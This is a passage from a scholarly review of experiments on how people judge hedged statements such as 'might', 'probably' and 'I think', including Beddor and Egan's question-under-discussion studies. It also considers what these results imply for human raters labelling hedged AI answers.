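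Several theories of "might" can accommodate this explanation. Expressivists, for example, hold that Smith's sentence is neither true nor false, so they need to explain what people are doing when they answer a question about whether it is false. Khoo reports Yalcin's suggestion that people answer a more sensible question instead. They may ask whether someone with Smith's evidence could reasonably accept what he said, to which the answer is yes, or whether someone with full information could, to which the answer is no. If Khoo's participants had Smith's evidence in mind, their low ratings for "false" were judgments that his statement was warranted.

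### Rudin's account

Rudin (2022), in *Asserting Epistemic Modals*, shows that speaker-only contextualism can also explain why people reject true "might" statements. The usual objection is that if Smith is only describing what his own knowledge leaves open, "no" should mean something like "No, you know that he's alive", and nobody understands it that way. Rudin keeps the speaker-only meaning of "might" but changes the account of assertion, so that speakers present their own information as having a certain property and propose that the information everyone shares gain it too.

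Let S again be the set of worlds that someone's information leaves open, and let p be the set in which Tony is dead. Then:

- "Tony is dead" requires that S ⊆ p. In words, Tony is dead in every world left open.
- "Tony might be dead" requires that S ∩ p ≠ ∅. In words, he is dead in at least one of them.

A hearer is entitled to reject an assertion outright if nothing they could learn would give their own information the property the assertion requires. Suppose there are three worlds, and Tony is dead in w₁ and w₂ but alive in w₃. Smith can't rule any of them out, so his set is {w₁, w₂, w₃}. He says that Tony might be dead, which is true because his set includes worlds in which Tony is dead. His colleague's set is {w₃}. Learning more only removes worlds from a set, so hers can never include one in which Tony is dead. She is therefore entitled to say "no", even though Smith's information makes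 his statement true.

In this simple form, a "might" statement never adds anything to the shared information, because that information either already has the required property or can't acquire it. Rudin therefore adds a ranking of possibilities, so that "might p" puts p among those that the participants treat as live. That seems right for the museum answer, which could alert a user who had never thought about Monday closures.

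Rudin's examples of outright rejection include "That's false", "You're wrong" and "No way". Someone who answers Smith with "That's false" may therefore only be rejecting Smith's statement, whereas someone who agrees on a questionnaire that "What Smith said is false" is presumably judging its truth. Raters could use a button labelled "Incorrect" on a rating form to do either.

### Can both sides be right?

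Another way to test the theories is to ask people whether two opposed statements can both be true. Relativists say no, because relative to any one judge's information, Joe either might be in Boston or can't be. Speaker-only contextualists say yes.

*Epistemic Modal Disagreement* (Katz and Salerno, 2015) put this question to 265 people, each of whom read one of four stories. In each story, one person says that something might be so, and a better-informed person says or thinks that it can't be.

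| Story | Relation between the two people | Both can be true |
|---|---|---|
| A man approaches who might be Fred | Each sees him separately | 62% |
| Joe might be in Boston | They are talking to each other | 37% |
| Sally might have missed her bus | One overhears the other at the stop | 74% |
| Joe might be in Boston | An FBI agent listens through a bug | About 50% |

Relativists would expect low figures throughout. Contextualists who pool the knowledge of people in the same conversation can explain the first three figures, but they would expect most people to say that Sally and the FBI agent can both be right.

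The second study undermines even this partial success. Katz and Salerno combined four relations between the speakers with four settings and found that the setting mattered more. Between 46% and 52% of answers said that the two speakers' claims conflicted, whether the speakers were talking to each other, eavesdropping or in unrelated conversations. But the figure was 39% for remarks about a performer in a coffee shop and 60% for a dispute in academic journals. The setting may matter because academics and FBI agents seem more likely to disagree with people. The study also didn't reproduce the earlier bus stop result. With an eavesdropper at a bus stop, only about 45% now said that both claims could be true. The question may be too hard for respondents. About a quarter of them failed to spot a flat contradiction about the price of a flight, and the study excluded them.

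Khoo and Phillips asked 240 people a similar question and added a comparison that resembles two raters judging one answer. Inspector A has seen evidence at the docks suggesting that Fat Tony died there, and Inspector B has seen security footage proving that he didn't. In some versions, the inspectors make opposing claims of their own. In others, each hears the Chief of Police say that Tony could have died at the docks, and A calls this true while B calls it false. Participants then rated the statement that at least one of the inspectors' claims must be false.

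Mean agreement was 5.96 when the claims concerned whether Tony died at the docks, but 4.38, not far above the middle of the scale, when they concerned whether he could have died there. Agreement did not differ significantly between cases where the inspectors made their own claims and cases where they judged the Chief's. That is a problem for contextualists as well as relativists, because if the Chief made a single claim with a single truth value, A and B can't both have judged it correctly.

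Participants could generally tell who was talking about whom. Mean agreement that one of the inspectors must be wrong was 2.64 when each spoke about his own twenty years of service, and 5.67 when both judged the Chief's claim to have served for twenty years. Khoo and Phillips conclude that "true" and "false" can themselves depend on the judge's situation when the claim is about the best available evidence, because one judge may have access to better evidence than another.

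Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to the museum raters' situation. When one assessor marks a possibility claim true and another marks it false, many people apparently don't think either has to be mistaken. However, the sentences used "could have", which can also describe something that was once possible but didn't happen. Khoo and Phillips think people are unlikely to read it that way in a police report. The ratings for these claims also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.10, so the average may combine ratings from people who were confident in opposite directions.

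### Taking it back

MacFarlane's argument for relativism also relies heavily on retraction, as when Sally says "I was wrong" about Joe. When Knobe and Yalcin extended the Fat Tony story so that both experts later said "I was wrong", their 82 participants agreed that Expert A was right to say so. Their average rating for Expert B was in the middle of the scale.

They then tried MacFarlane's own example on 159 people. Sally considers everything she knows, concludes that she can't be sure, and says, "Joe might be in Boston." George then gets an email from Joe, who is in Berkeley. Participants tended to agree that it would be appropriate for Sally to take back what she said, but not that what she said was false. In a version where she said "Joe is in Boston", they agreed with both claims.

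"Appropriate" is weaker than MacFarlane's rule, though, which requires speakers to retract. Marques (2024), in *Falsity and Retraction*, therefore repeated the experiment with 203 people in the United States, asking whether Sally was required to take the statement back. In a Spanish version, 334 people rated whether Sara's statement "José puede estar en Barcelona" was false, whether it was appropriate for her to retract it, and whether she was required to. Marques also reports an experiment by the philosopher Markus Kneer that compared "appropriate" with "required". The table gives mean agreement on the seven-point scale, rounded to one decimal place except where Marques gives only approximate figures.

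| Experiment | It is false | Taking it back is appropriate | Taking it back is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Yalcin, "might" | About 3 | About 5.5 | – |
| Kneer, "might" | – | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Marques, United States, "might" | 3.5 | – | 3.3 |
| Marques, Spain, "puede" | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Marques, Spain, plain statement | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

A relativist could object that "required" is too strong a word for casual conversation, so people would resist it whatever Sally had said. Marques's American results give this some support, since participants were also less willing to say that Sally was required to take back a plain statement than to call it false. But Spanish participants agreed (mean 5.4) that Sara was required to take back the plain statement, and disagreed that she was required to take back the hedged one.

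The comparison with plain statements has another weakness. Sally says "Joe is in Boston" just after concluding that she can't know where he is. Participants may have wanted her to take the statement back partly because she had no grounds for making it.

Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, review the experiments and conclude that people think it is appropriate but not required to retract a "might" statement whose content proves false. They doubt that judgements about what is appropriate can show when a sentence is true, because people have other reasons to take things back. Marques gives the example of someone who truthfully says that there is a petrol station round the corner, then realises that the listener will assume it is open. Knobe and Yalcin offer an explanation close to Khoo's. They suggest that Sally is trying to undo her statement's effect on the conversation,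 rather than admitting that it was false.

Kneer and Marsili find a similar pattern for plain assertions. In their interpretation, people generally think it is acceptable for speakers to say what their evidence supports, even if it turns out to be false. So judging whether a statement should have been made doesn't settle whether it was true.

### What this means for raters

People give different answers when asked whether a "might" statement is false, whether they would reject it, and whether it should be taken back. If raters respond as these participants did, they will tend to say that "It may be closed on Mondays" isn't false, that they would reply "No, it's open", and that it would be appropriate for the model to withdraw the answer but not required. Two raters who agree on all this could still label the answer differently if one takes "incorrect" to mean "false" and the other takes it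 to mean "I would say no to this". SimpleQA's rule counts a hedged contradiction as incorrect, which may suit a test of knowledge, but most of these participants didn't use "false" that way.

The evidence for this is narrower than the number of experiments suggests. Most of them reuse the stories of Fat Tony and Joe in Boston, and Katz and Salerno's second study shows how much the choice of story can matter. Most participants were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and Marques's Spanish participants were mainly university students and academics. None of the participants in these experiments had the guidelines or practice that raters have.

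The content of the "might" statement is also false in nearly every story, so the experiments don't show how people judge "Fat Tony might be dead" when he is dead, or how readily they call hedged statements true in general. If people are reluctant to call any hedged statement false, the low ratings for falsity are weaker evidence about whose information counts.

Participants may also understand "true" differently. Marques cites Domaneschi and Vignolo, who argue that some people take it to mean true given the facts of the story, and others true given what the speaker believed. The stories make it easy to judge by the speaker's beliefs because they describe the speaker's evidence and present it as good. Expert B has examined a convincing fake, and Sally has gone through everything she knows. A rater who reads "It may be closed on Mondays" usually has no such account of the model's evidence,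 and could be less generous than these participants for that reason alone.

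## Does the verdict depend on the question the judge wants answered?

Knobe and Yalcin asked people whether Expert B had spoken truly, but gave them no reason for wanting to know. In ordinary life, people usually have a reason for asking. A detective might ask because Fat Tony is a suspect in a new murder, or because the police are deciding whether to keep employing Expert B. "No, he's alive" would help a detective looking for Tony, but not one reviewing the expert's work.

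Linguists use the term "question under discussion" for the question that people in a conversation are trying to answer at a given moment, whether or not anyone has asked it aloud. Roberts (2017), in *Agreeing and Assessing*, models this question as a way of dividing the possible worlds the speakers jointly leave open. "Is the museum open on Mondays?" divides them into two groups, and a statement is relevant if it rules out at least one group. Large questions can contain smaller ones, as when a tourist choosing a day to visit needs to know whether the museum is open on Mondays.

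Strictly applied, this definition makes "It may be closed on Mondays" irrelevant, because it rules out neither group. That seems wrong, and Roberts suggests a looser definition that also counts a statement as relevant if it bears on how likely one of the answers is. The museum answer is then relevant because it gives the user information about the chance of closure. The model's knowledge matters to the user only as a guide to that chance.

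### The lost keys

Beddor and Egan (2018), in *Might do better*, compare two versions of a dialogue about lost keys. In both, Alex says the keys might be in the car, and Billy says no, because Billy was still holding them when the two came indoors. In the friendly version, Alex replies, "I was wrong." In the other, tempers are short and Billy adds, "Why did you say that?" Alex replies, "All I said was that they might be there."

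Both replies sound natural, although Alex's evidence and the location of the keys are the same in each. Relativists can easily explain "I was wrong" but not Alex's refusal to back down, and speaker-only contextualists have the opposite problem. The question under discussion differs between the two versions. In the friendly version it is where the keys are, and in the quarrel Billy has also raised the question of whether Alex was justified in mentioning the car.

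Fitts (2024), in *Relevance in Epistemic Modal Disagreement*, explains such differences without supposing that the truth of Alex's statement changes. People searching for something want to know which possibility is actual. Hearing that somebody's earlier evidence left another possibility open doesn't help them, so a speaker who insists on this sounds odd unless someone has asked for a defence, as Billy does with "Why did you say that?" In another of Fitts's examples, Jones is looking for Bob and says that Bob might be in his office. Smith notices a note on the door saying that Bob has left for the day. Jones can say "I guess I was wrong", but it would be bizarre to reply "Sure, but what I said was true."

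In Fitts's most useful examples, the speaker states which information a "might" claim is based on. Magellan and Drake are looking for Atlantis with the help of an old scroll. Magellan points ahead and says that, given what the scroll says, Atlantis might be right there. Drake replies that they are looking at open sea. If Magellan then repeats that, given the scroll, Atlantis might be there, he is correct about the scroll but sounds ridiculous. An atheist Bible scholar, however, can say that Judas might have been a good man given what a new manuscript says, and can repeat this to an indignant believer without sounding odd, because the scholar was only ever talking about the manuscript.

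Magellan's second remark is true, so it must sound odd because it is irrelevant to the search. This is another reason to doubt that "I was wrong" shows that a "might" statement was false. Fitts has not tested these judgements on other people, though the contrast between the explorer and the scholar seems fairly clear.

### Whose conversation sets the question?

Roberts is a contextualist and keeps the usual meaning of "might". In Roberts's account, a bare reply such as "no" or "that's false" targets the part of the earlier remark that was at issue, meaning the part that bore on the question under discussion at the time. If someone says "Edna, a fearless leader, started the descent", the reply "No, that's not true" denies that she started the descent. It can't deny that she is a fearless leader, because the speaker mentioned that only as an aside.

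When people dispute a "might" sentence, they are often disputing the claim embedded in it. Quinn asks why Louise has stopped coming to meetings, and Alex says that she might be too busy with her dissertation. Rob replies, "No she isn't—she filed it last month!" Rob is denying that Louise is busy, because her being busy would answer Quinn's question and the state of Alex's knowledge would not. In the game Mastermind, however, the question is what Pascal can infer from the hints so far. If he asks "Might there be two reds?" and Mordecai says "No", Mordecai means that Pascal's own evidence already rules out two reds. Roberts argues in a companion paper that in most contexts, unlike this one, replies don't concern the speaker's evidence.

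Roberts builds here on Simons (2007), *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition*, whose examples mostly involve verbs such as "think" and "hear". In one example, someone is asked why Louise isn't coming to meetings and answers, "Henry thinks that she's left town." A third person, who has seen Louise in the supermarket, objects, "But she hasn't." The objection doesn't dispute that Henry thinks so. Simons describes it as "in no way a denial" of what the speaker said, since it only rejects Louise's departure as an answer to the question. If the question had been what was bothering Henry, his opinion would have been the main point. Simons mentions "probable" and "likely" as expressions that can qualify a main point in the same way.

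Other contextualists have applied the idea to "might". On this view, a rater who marks the museum answer wrong may be denying that the museum is closed while accepting that the model's whole sentence was true. The idea is also appealing because it treats "might" and "I think" alike, and Phillips and Mandelkern (2020) found in *Eavesdropping* that judgements about the two follow the same patterns.

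Beddor and Egan take a different route. They keep the relativist truth condition but drop the assumption that assessors always apply it to themselves. On their view, which they call flexible relativism, "might p" expresses a property, that of lacking information that rules out p. One person can have this property while another lacks it, so they represent the statement's content as a set of pairs:

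- "Might p" = {⟨w, a⟩ : a's information in w leaves p open}

In each pair ⟨w, a⟩, w is a possible world and a is someone in it who might judge the statement. If w is the actual world, ⟨w, model⟩ belongs to the set for "It may be closed on Mondays" and ⟨w, rater⟩ does not. Anyone who calls the statement true or false therefore has to pick a pair. Beddor and Egan suggest that "true" has an unspoken slot for the pair, so "That's true" can mean true from the speaker's standpoint or from the assessor's.

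They add a rule to predict which standpoint assessors will use. Other things being equal, assessors use the one most relevant to the question under discussion in their own conversation. If they want to know whether the embedded content is true, they use the best information available, which is usually their own, but they use the speaker's information when the question is whether the speaker was competent.

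This rule also helps with judges who know less than the speaker, who were a problem for simpler versions of relativism. Watson, who has no idea who committed a crime, can still say that if Holmes sees no possibility that the gardener did it, Holmes is right. Watson wants to know who did it, and Holmes's information is the best guide to that, so he judges from Holmes's standpoint.

Beddor and Egan think that assessors are influenced by charity as well as by the question under discussion, and so lean towards a standpoint from which the statement comes out true. When nobody has set a question, Beddor and Egan expect people to waver, guess at different questions, and often fall back on charity, which normally favours the speaker. They use this to explain why most of Knobe and Yalcin's participants sided with Expert B. It could also explain why the results were more mixed when Fat Tony gave a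 verdict on the expert's remark, because participants then had two speakers to be charitable to.

Beddor and Egan let the question affect judgments of truth, but not rejection or retraction. They suggest that accepting a statement means taking it to be true from one's own present standpoint, and that rejecting it means declining to do so. Someone who knows that Tony is alive can therefore say "no" to "Fat Tony might be dead" whatever the question, while calling it true from the expert's standpoint. This fits Khoo's finding that people were much more willing to reject such a statement than to call it false.

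On Roberts's account, the conversation that matters is the one in which the speaker made the statement. Beddor and Egan instead look to the conversation in which someone judges it, which may take place a week later and among strangers. An experimenter can distinguish between the two accounts by keeping the speaker's words and evidence the same and changing only the reason someone later asks about the statement.

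### Six experiments

Beddor and Egan ran six experiments of this kind on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In each experiment, all participants read the same hedged statement, followed by one of two continuations. A character asks whether the statement is true, either to find out about its embedded content or to find out whether the speaker was competent. In five of the experiments, participants then chose the reply they thought was correct, and the table gives the share who chose "False" or "No".

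| Experiment | Hedged statement | Answers analysed | Denied when the question is the content | Denied when the question is competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Accuphine might cure you" | 104 | 85% | 67% |
| 2 | "Fat Tony might be dead" | 120 | 59% | 33% |
| 4 | "Fat Tony is probably dead" | 224 | 69% | 53% |
| 5 | "You probably don't have strep throat" | 221 | 74% | 39% |
| 6 | The same, with more explicit replies | 229 | 73% | 17% |

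All five differences are statistically significant and in the direction that Beddor and Egan predicted.

In the first experiment, John has a rare disease, and his doctor says a new drug called accuphine might cure him. Nobody could tell from the published research whether it works. A medical researcher John knows has learned that it doesn't work and would probably harm him. John asks her whether what his doctor said is true. In one version he is deciding whether to take the drug, and in the other he already knows it doesn't work and is deciding whether to change doctors.

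Two thirds of participants chose "False" even when John was only asking about his doctor's competence. Beddor and Egan suspect that some forgot why he was asking, or could not ignore the drug's danger. An anonymous reviewer suggested that "might cure you", like "may cause drowsiness", can describe what a drug does. If participants read the doctor's remark this way, it was false whatever the doctor knew.

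The second experiment returned to Fat Tony's faked death and made the purpose of the question more explicit. A week after the forensic expert says that Tony might be dead, a detective asks whether that is true. In the content version, the detective is investigating the murder of one of Tony's enemies and asks a criminal informant who knows that Tony is alive. In the competence version, the detective is reviewing the original investigation and asks another forensic expert, who has conclusive new evidence that Tony is alive. This time, most participants denied the statement when the detective was looking for a killer, and most affirmed it when the detective was reviewing the expert's work.

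In the third experiment, Beddor and Egan used the same two versions but asked participants which question the detective most wanted answered. They analysed answers from 117 participants. Among those who read the content version, 89% said it was whether Tony was alive. Among those who read the competence version, 80% said it was whether the original investigation had been competent. Most readers could therefore identify the question under discussion.

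The fourth experiment changed "might be dead" to "is probably dead", and the informant and the second forensic expert now knew only that Tony was likely to be alive. The results were less clear, because slightly more than half of the participants denied the statement even in the competence version. Beddor and Egan think the vagueness of "probably" may have contributed. The story describes the planted evidence as highly compelling, but some readers may have thought that it still didn't make Tony's death probable.

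The fifth experiment therefore included numbers. John's doctor runs a test that indicates a 75% chance that he doesn't have strep throat, and tells him that he probably doesn't have it. Two days later a throat culture comes back positive, which indicates a 90% chance that he does. John asks a second doctor whether what the first one said is true, either to decide whether to take antibiotics or to find out whether he can rely on the first doctor. The sixth experiment repeated this story but replaced "No, it's not" and "Yes, it is" with "No, what she said isn't true" and "Yes, what she said is true".

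However, the two versions of these stories differ in more than the purpose of the question. In the competence version of the strep story, participants read that the second doctor has reviewed the initial tests and found no mistakes in how the first doctor interpreted them. The fifth experiment then asks which reply would be correct "given this". The content version contains no such reassurance. Some of the 35-point difference may therefore come from reminding participants that the first doctor had good evidence. The two versions of the drug story are better matched, because both repeat that nobody could tell from the published research whether accuphine worked, and the difference there was only 18 points. The question under discussion probably affects verdicts, but the strep experiments may exaggerate how much.

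### Are people just denying the embedded content?

Contextualists have a simple explanation for the first two experiments. When the question is whether Tony is dead, people who say "No, it's not" may be denying only that he is dead. When the question is whether the expert did a good job, a reply about Tony would be irrelevant, so participants consider the whole sentence and call it true. The question would then affect what people are denying, and the expert's statement could have the same truth value for everyone.

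Beddor and Egan couldn't test this explanation with "might". For a relativist, any assessor whose information makes "might p" false can also deny p. "Probably" allows the two to come apart. "Probably p" is true relative to a body of information if the probability of p given that information is above some threshold t. In the strep story, p is the claim that John does not have strep:

- On the first doctor's information, Pr(p) = 0.75.
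- On the second doctor's information, Pr(p) = 0.10.

For any threshold between these values, "You probably don't have strep throat" is true on the first doctor's information and false on the second's. But the second doctor doesn't know that the patient has strep throat. Beddor and Egan argue that participants would therefore have had no reason to choose "No" if they were only denying the embedded claim, "You don't have strep throat". Yet about three quarters of them chose "No" when John was asking about antibiotics.

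This argument assumes that people won't deny something unless they know it is false. But the second doctor thinks the embedded content is 90% likely to be false, and has just seen a positive throat culture. Many doctors would say "No, you've got strep" on that evidence and write a prescription. Participants who expected the second doctor to say this could have chosen "No" while thinking only about whether John had strep. The same applies to the fourth experiment, in which the informant has heard from accomplices that Tony is likely to be alive. So the switch to "probably" shows that people will deny such a statement without being certain that its content is false, and a contextualist can accept that.

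Roberts's work suggests another reply, which is that people can also object to how likely a speaker makes something sound. In one of Roberts's examples, a young detective says that a victim's wife might be the murderer, and a senior colleague answers, "I disagree. It's highly unlikely, given her alibi." The colleague accepts that the wife could be guilty but objects to the suggestion that this is a serious prospect. The second doctor could be objecting to the first doctor's "probably" in a similar way. However, Roberts finds "That's false" out of place in a closely related example where "I disagree" sounds fine, so this kind of objection probably can't explain verdicts about truth.

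A better test would use a less decisive throat culture, one that left a 40% chance that John didn't have strep. "You probably don't have strep" would still be false on the second doctor's information, but few people would flatly tell John that he had strep when the chance was only 60%. If most participants still chose "No", it would be hard to argue that they were denying only the embedded content.

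The sixth experiment is stronger evidence than the fourth and fifth. Beddor and Egan designed it to check whether participants had answered the wrong question by taking "it" in "No, it's not" to refer to the diagnosis. The new replies mention "what she said", and Simons, too, distinguishes between denying what someone said and rejecting it as an answer. If many participants in the fifth experiment had been thinking only of the diagnosis, the explicit wording should have reduced the share of denials in the content version, but that share only went from 74% to 73%. In the competence version it fell from 39% to 17%, so perhaps some participants there had misread "it". The two experiments had different participants, so this comparison is rough.

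Even the explicit wording may not settle the matter, because people often report hedged statements without the hedge. John could tell a friend that the doctor said he didn't have strep, leaving out "probably", and then complain that what she said wasn't true. Beddor and Egan give an opposing example. If Alex said she heard that Sarah will come to a party, and someone asks whether what Alex said is true, it is hard to hear "No, it's not" as meaning that Sarah won't come. They admit that intuitions about this are murky. It may also be easier to drop "probably" from a report than "she heard that".

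### Can contextualists explain the effect in other ways?

Contextualists could also say that the question under discussion affects what people think the speaker meant. When John wants to know whether he has strep, participants might take the first doctor to have said that he probably doesn't have it given the results of both tests. When he wants to know whether the first doctor is competent, they might take her to have been talking only about the first test. Beddor and Egan reply that the first interpretation makes little sense, because she hadn't seen the results of the throat culture and would have said so if asked, and the second doctor knows this. Dowell's version of contextualism also has trouble here, because a reasonable hearer would take the first doctor to have the same information in mind in both versions of the story.

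Roberts's account may be harder to dismiss. Beddor and Egan say it can't explain their results, because the question in the speaker's conversation never changes. But their characters are replying to someone other than the speaker. The second doctor is replying to John, who has asked his own question in a new conversation, and Roberts's rule about what a reply targets covers questions as well as assertions. A contextualist could say that John's need for antibiotics makes the diagnosis the part of his question that is at issue. This extends Roberts's account, and the contextualist would still have to explain why participants accepted "what she said isn't true".

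On von Fintel and Gillies's theory, a bare "might" statement makes several claims available to hearers. Beddor and Egan concede that the theory can fit the data with one change. If hearers judge the statement by the claim most relevant to their question, rather than by the strongest one on which they have an opinion, the theory makes the same predictions as flexible relativism. The expert's remark about Fat Tony makes two claims available, one about the expert's own information and one about the combined information of the expert and the informant. A detective looking for Tony needs the claim about the combined information, which is false, while a detective reviewing the expert's work needs the claim about the expert's own information, which is true.

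The same adjustment works for update semantics, an approach similar to expressivism. It treats a "might" statement as a test that a body of information passes if it leaves the embedded content open. The question under discussion then determines which body of information an assessor tests. Since all three theories predict the same verdicts about truth, Beddor and Egan leave the choice between them to other evidence or considerations such as simplicity.

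### Why did so many people answer the other way?

In the second experiment, 41% of participants affirmed the expert's statement although the detective wanted to know whether Tony was dead, and 33% denied it although the detective was asking about competence. Some of them had probably misidentified the question. But in the third experiment, only 11% of readers misidentified it in the content version. Even if the same share did so in the second experiment and all of them affirmed the statement, that leaves about 30% of participants whose answers need another explanation. The same calculation leaves about 13% for the competence version. These figures are rough because different people took part in the two experiments.

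Beddor and Egan reasonably explain the 41% by proposing that people differ in how much weight they give to charity and to the question under discussion. Someone who puts charity first will look for a standpoint from which the expert's statement is true and find one in the expert's own evidence, even if the detective only cares about Tony.

Charity doesn't explain why between 17% and 67% of participants, depending on the version, denied the statement in the competence versions. In those versions, charity and the question both give assessors a reason to take the speaker's standpoint and call the statement true. Beddor and Egan suggest that the denials may reflect confusion, high stakes, the vagueness of "probably", or further principles that they don't specify. Some participants may always judge by what they themselves know, as the simpler relativists supposed, or may treat a hedged statement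 as false whenever its content is false or unlikely. Because each person gave only one answer, these experiments can't distinguish people with a settled habit from people who were unsure and guessed.

### What question does a rating form set?

None of these participants was judging a model's output, so applying the findings to raters is an inference. If raters behave similarly, their verdicts on "It may be closed on Mondays" will depend partly on what they think the verdict is for. Raters asked "Is this accurate?" will focus on the museum's opening hours, and those who have the hours will tend to mark the answer wrong. If the question is "Did the model answer responsibly?", raters will focus on the evidence the model had and should judge the answer more favourably, at least if they can see that evidence or are willing to assume it was reasonable.

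The purpose of a rating could affect the verdict even when the wording of the form stays the same. In both versions of the experiments, the characters asked essentially the same question, whether what somebody had said was true, but participants' answers shifted with the reason for asking. Raters may therefore answer "Is this accurate?" differently depending on whether they have read that the labels will measure a model's knowledge or its caution.

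An instruction such as "Rate this response" specifies neither question, so raters have to choose one. Beddor and Egan would expect people in this position to lean towards charity, but raters may not. A reference answer printed beside the model's answer suggests that the opening hours are what matters, and people whose job is to find errors have less reason to be charitable. One rater may imagine a visitor choosing a day and mark the museum answer wrong, while another imagines a developer deciding whether to trust the model and marks it right.

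## Does "I think" divide people as "might" does?

A model that doesn't have the museum's opening hours could answer "I think it's closed on Mondays" instead of "It may be closed on Mondays". The "I think" version ought to be easier to judge because it makes clear whose mind the sentence is about, while "may" leaves it unclear whose information counts. If Sally says "I think Joe is in Boston" and she does think so, she has apparently told the truth even if Joe is somewhere else.

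People seldom respond to "I think" as a remark about the speaker. Von Fintel and Gillies observe that when someone says "I think it's raining out", a hearer who disagrees says "No, it isn't". "No, you don't" would sound bizarre, even though only that reply contradicts the whole sentence. If people can ignore the hedge when they deny an "I think" statement, perhaps they also ignore "might", in which case their denials are poor evidence of what "might" means.

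Phillips and Mandelkern compared "might" with "I think" in *Eavesdropping*. They repeated three earlier experiments on Mechanical Turk, one each from Knobe and Yalcin, Beddor and Egan, and Khoo and Phillips, and added versions in which the speaker says "I think".

### The experiments

In the first experiment, 242 participants read the story about Sally, who says "Joe is in Boston", "Joe might be in Boston" or "I think Joe is in Boston" just before George gets Joe's email from Berkeley. As in the original study, people agreed much more strongly that it was appropriate to take back the "might" statement than that the statement was false. The same was true of "I think", but for the plain statement the difference was not significant.

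The second experiment used the story about strep throat, with the first doctor saying either "You probably don't have strep throat" or "I don't think you have strep throat". Phillips and Mandelkern analysed 473 answers, leaving out 27 people who misremembered the first doctor's words. John asked whether this was true either to decide about antibiotics or to check on his doctor, and his reason affected participants' answers about as much with "I don't think" as with "probably". Taken literally, "I don't think you have strep throat" is true as long as the doctor didn't believe he had it, and nothing in the story suggests that she did. Three quarters of participants still chose "No, it's not" when John was asking about antibiotics.

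In the third experiment, 405 participants read about the two inspectors investigating Fat Tony's death and rated whether at least one of the inspectors' claims must be false. The new versions used "I think Fat Tony died at the docks".

| Result | Plain statement | "Might", "probably" or "could have" | "I think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: gap between "appropriate to take back" and "false", in standard deviations | 0.36 (not significant) | 1.69 | 0.88 |
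| Experiment 2: "No, it's not", when John is deciding about antibiotics | – | 83% | 75% |
| Experiment 2: "No, it's not", when John is asking about his doctor | – | 29% | 27% |
| Experiment 3: one claim must be false, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 4.62 | 5.16 |

The third result is the most surprising, because if "I think" only described the speaker, both inspectors could be telling the truth when one thinks that Tony died at the docks and the other thinks that he didn't. Mean agreement that one of them must be wrong was only 3.42 when each inspector talked about his own years of service, where both can also be right, but 5.16 when they used "I think". The "I think" mean didn't differ significantly between inspectors who spoke for themselves and inspectors who judged the Chief.

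But people did not treat "I think" exactly like the modals. In the first experiment, they were more willing to call "I think Joe is in Boston" false than "Joe might be in Boston" (p = 0.016), so the gap for "I think" is only about half as large. In the third, "I think" fell midway between the plain statement and "could have", and its difference from "could have" was just short of significance (p = 0.054). Phillips and Mandelkern suggest that "I think" makes a stronger claim than "might", so people treat it more like a plain statement. The first story may also have contributed. It says that Sally has concluded she can't be sure, but never that she believes Joe is in Boston, so some participants may have doubted that she did.

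### From "I think" back to "might"

Phillips and Mandelkern start from what makes "I think Joe is in Boston" true. If Sally was confident that Joe was there and ready to act on it, George's later email cannot change the fact that she believed it, just as a throat culture cannot change what a doctor thought two days earlier. A relativist account of "I think", on which its truth depends on what a later judge knows, is therefore implausible.

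The other theories designed for "might" also fit "I think" poorly. Expressivists would have to say that "I think Joe is in Boston" is neither true nor false, but it seems plainly true if Sally says it and has that belief. Contextualists who count other people's information would have to say that Sally's statement about her own mind could be false because somebody else had better evidence.

So something else must explain why people call these statements false, presumably the way they use words like "true", "false" and "no". We need such an explanation for "I think" anyway, and verdicts on "might" and "probably" follow much the same pattern. One explanation is simpler than several, so the same one probably covers all three. In that case, the verdicts don't show that "might" has a relativist meaning.

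They also don't show that it lacks one. Phillips and Mandelkern allow that relativism or expressivism may have other support, such as the way "might" behaves inside longer sentences. But relativists have relied heavily on the verdicts of eavesdroppers and other better-informed assessors, so they lose more than contextualists do if those verdicts are uninformative.

### What could explain both?

Phillips and Mandelkern sketch two explanations. The one they prefer extends Khoo's account of "no", on which someone who rejects a "might" statement is refusing to leave a possibility open. They argue that "I think you have strep throat" also asks hearers to leave a possibility open:

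1. If everyone accepts the statement, it becomes common ground that the doctor believes John has strep.
2. Suppose it were also common ground that he doesn't have strep. Everyone would then take it for granted that the doctor believed that as well.
3. The doctor would have contradictory beliefs. If her beliefs are consistent, the common ground must leave open that John has strep.

A hearer can accept that the doctor was sincere and still object to leaving this possibility open. Phillips and Mandelkern propose that people asked whether a statement is true often answer the related question of whether it was a good proposal. A patient needs the proposal to fit the facts when deciding about antibiotics, but cares whether it fitted the doctor's evidence when checking up on the doctor.

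This explanation has two weaknesses. First, Khoo's participants were willing to say "no" to a "might" statement without calling it false, so people can keep the two questions apart. Phillips and Mandelkern accept this and say only that people move "somewhat freely" between them, which is plausible but makes it hard to predict when they will. The second weakness is more serious and comes from the strep story. Even after the throat culture, there is a 10% chance that John doesn't have strep, so it was right to leave that possibility open. The explanation can account for most participants saying "No" only if a speaker who uses "probably" or "I don't think" is proposing something stronger, perhaps that John treat not having strep as the likelier possibility. Phillips and Mandelkern agree that these expressions are stronger than "might", but they don't work out what the stronger proposal is.

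According to the second explanation, "might" and "I think" soften an assertion but are not part of what the speaker asserts. Sally puts forward two claims, that Joe is in Boston and that she thinks he is. A judge can respond to either, depending on the question under discussion. This takes the explanation that contextualists can give of Beddor and Egan's results and applies it to "I think".

Beddor and Egan had argued against this kind of explanation because the second doctor isn't certain that John has strep. Phillips and Mandelkern reply that participants had to choose between "yes" and "no", and may have picked the answer more likely to be right about the diagnosis. They suggest checking this by having the first doctor say flatly "You don't have strep throat". If people were reluctant to call even that false given a 90% test result, it would be hard to argue that they were denying the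 diagnosis in the hedged versions. The strep results seem easier to explain on the second account than on the first, because the second needs no extra assumption about what "probably" proposes.

### Can relativists treat the two differently?

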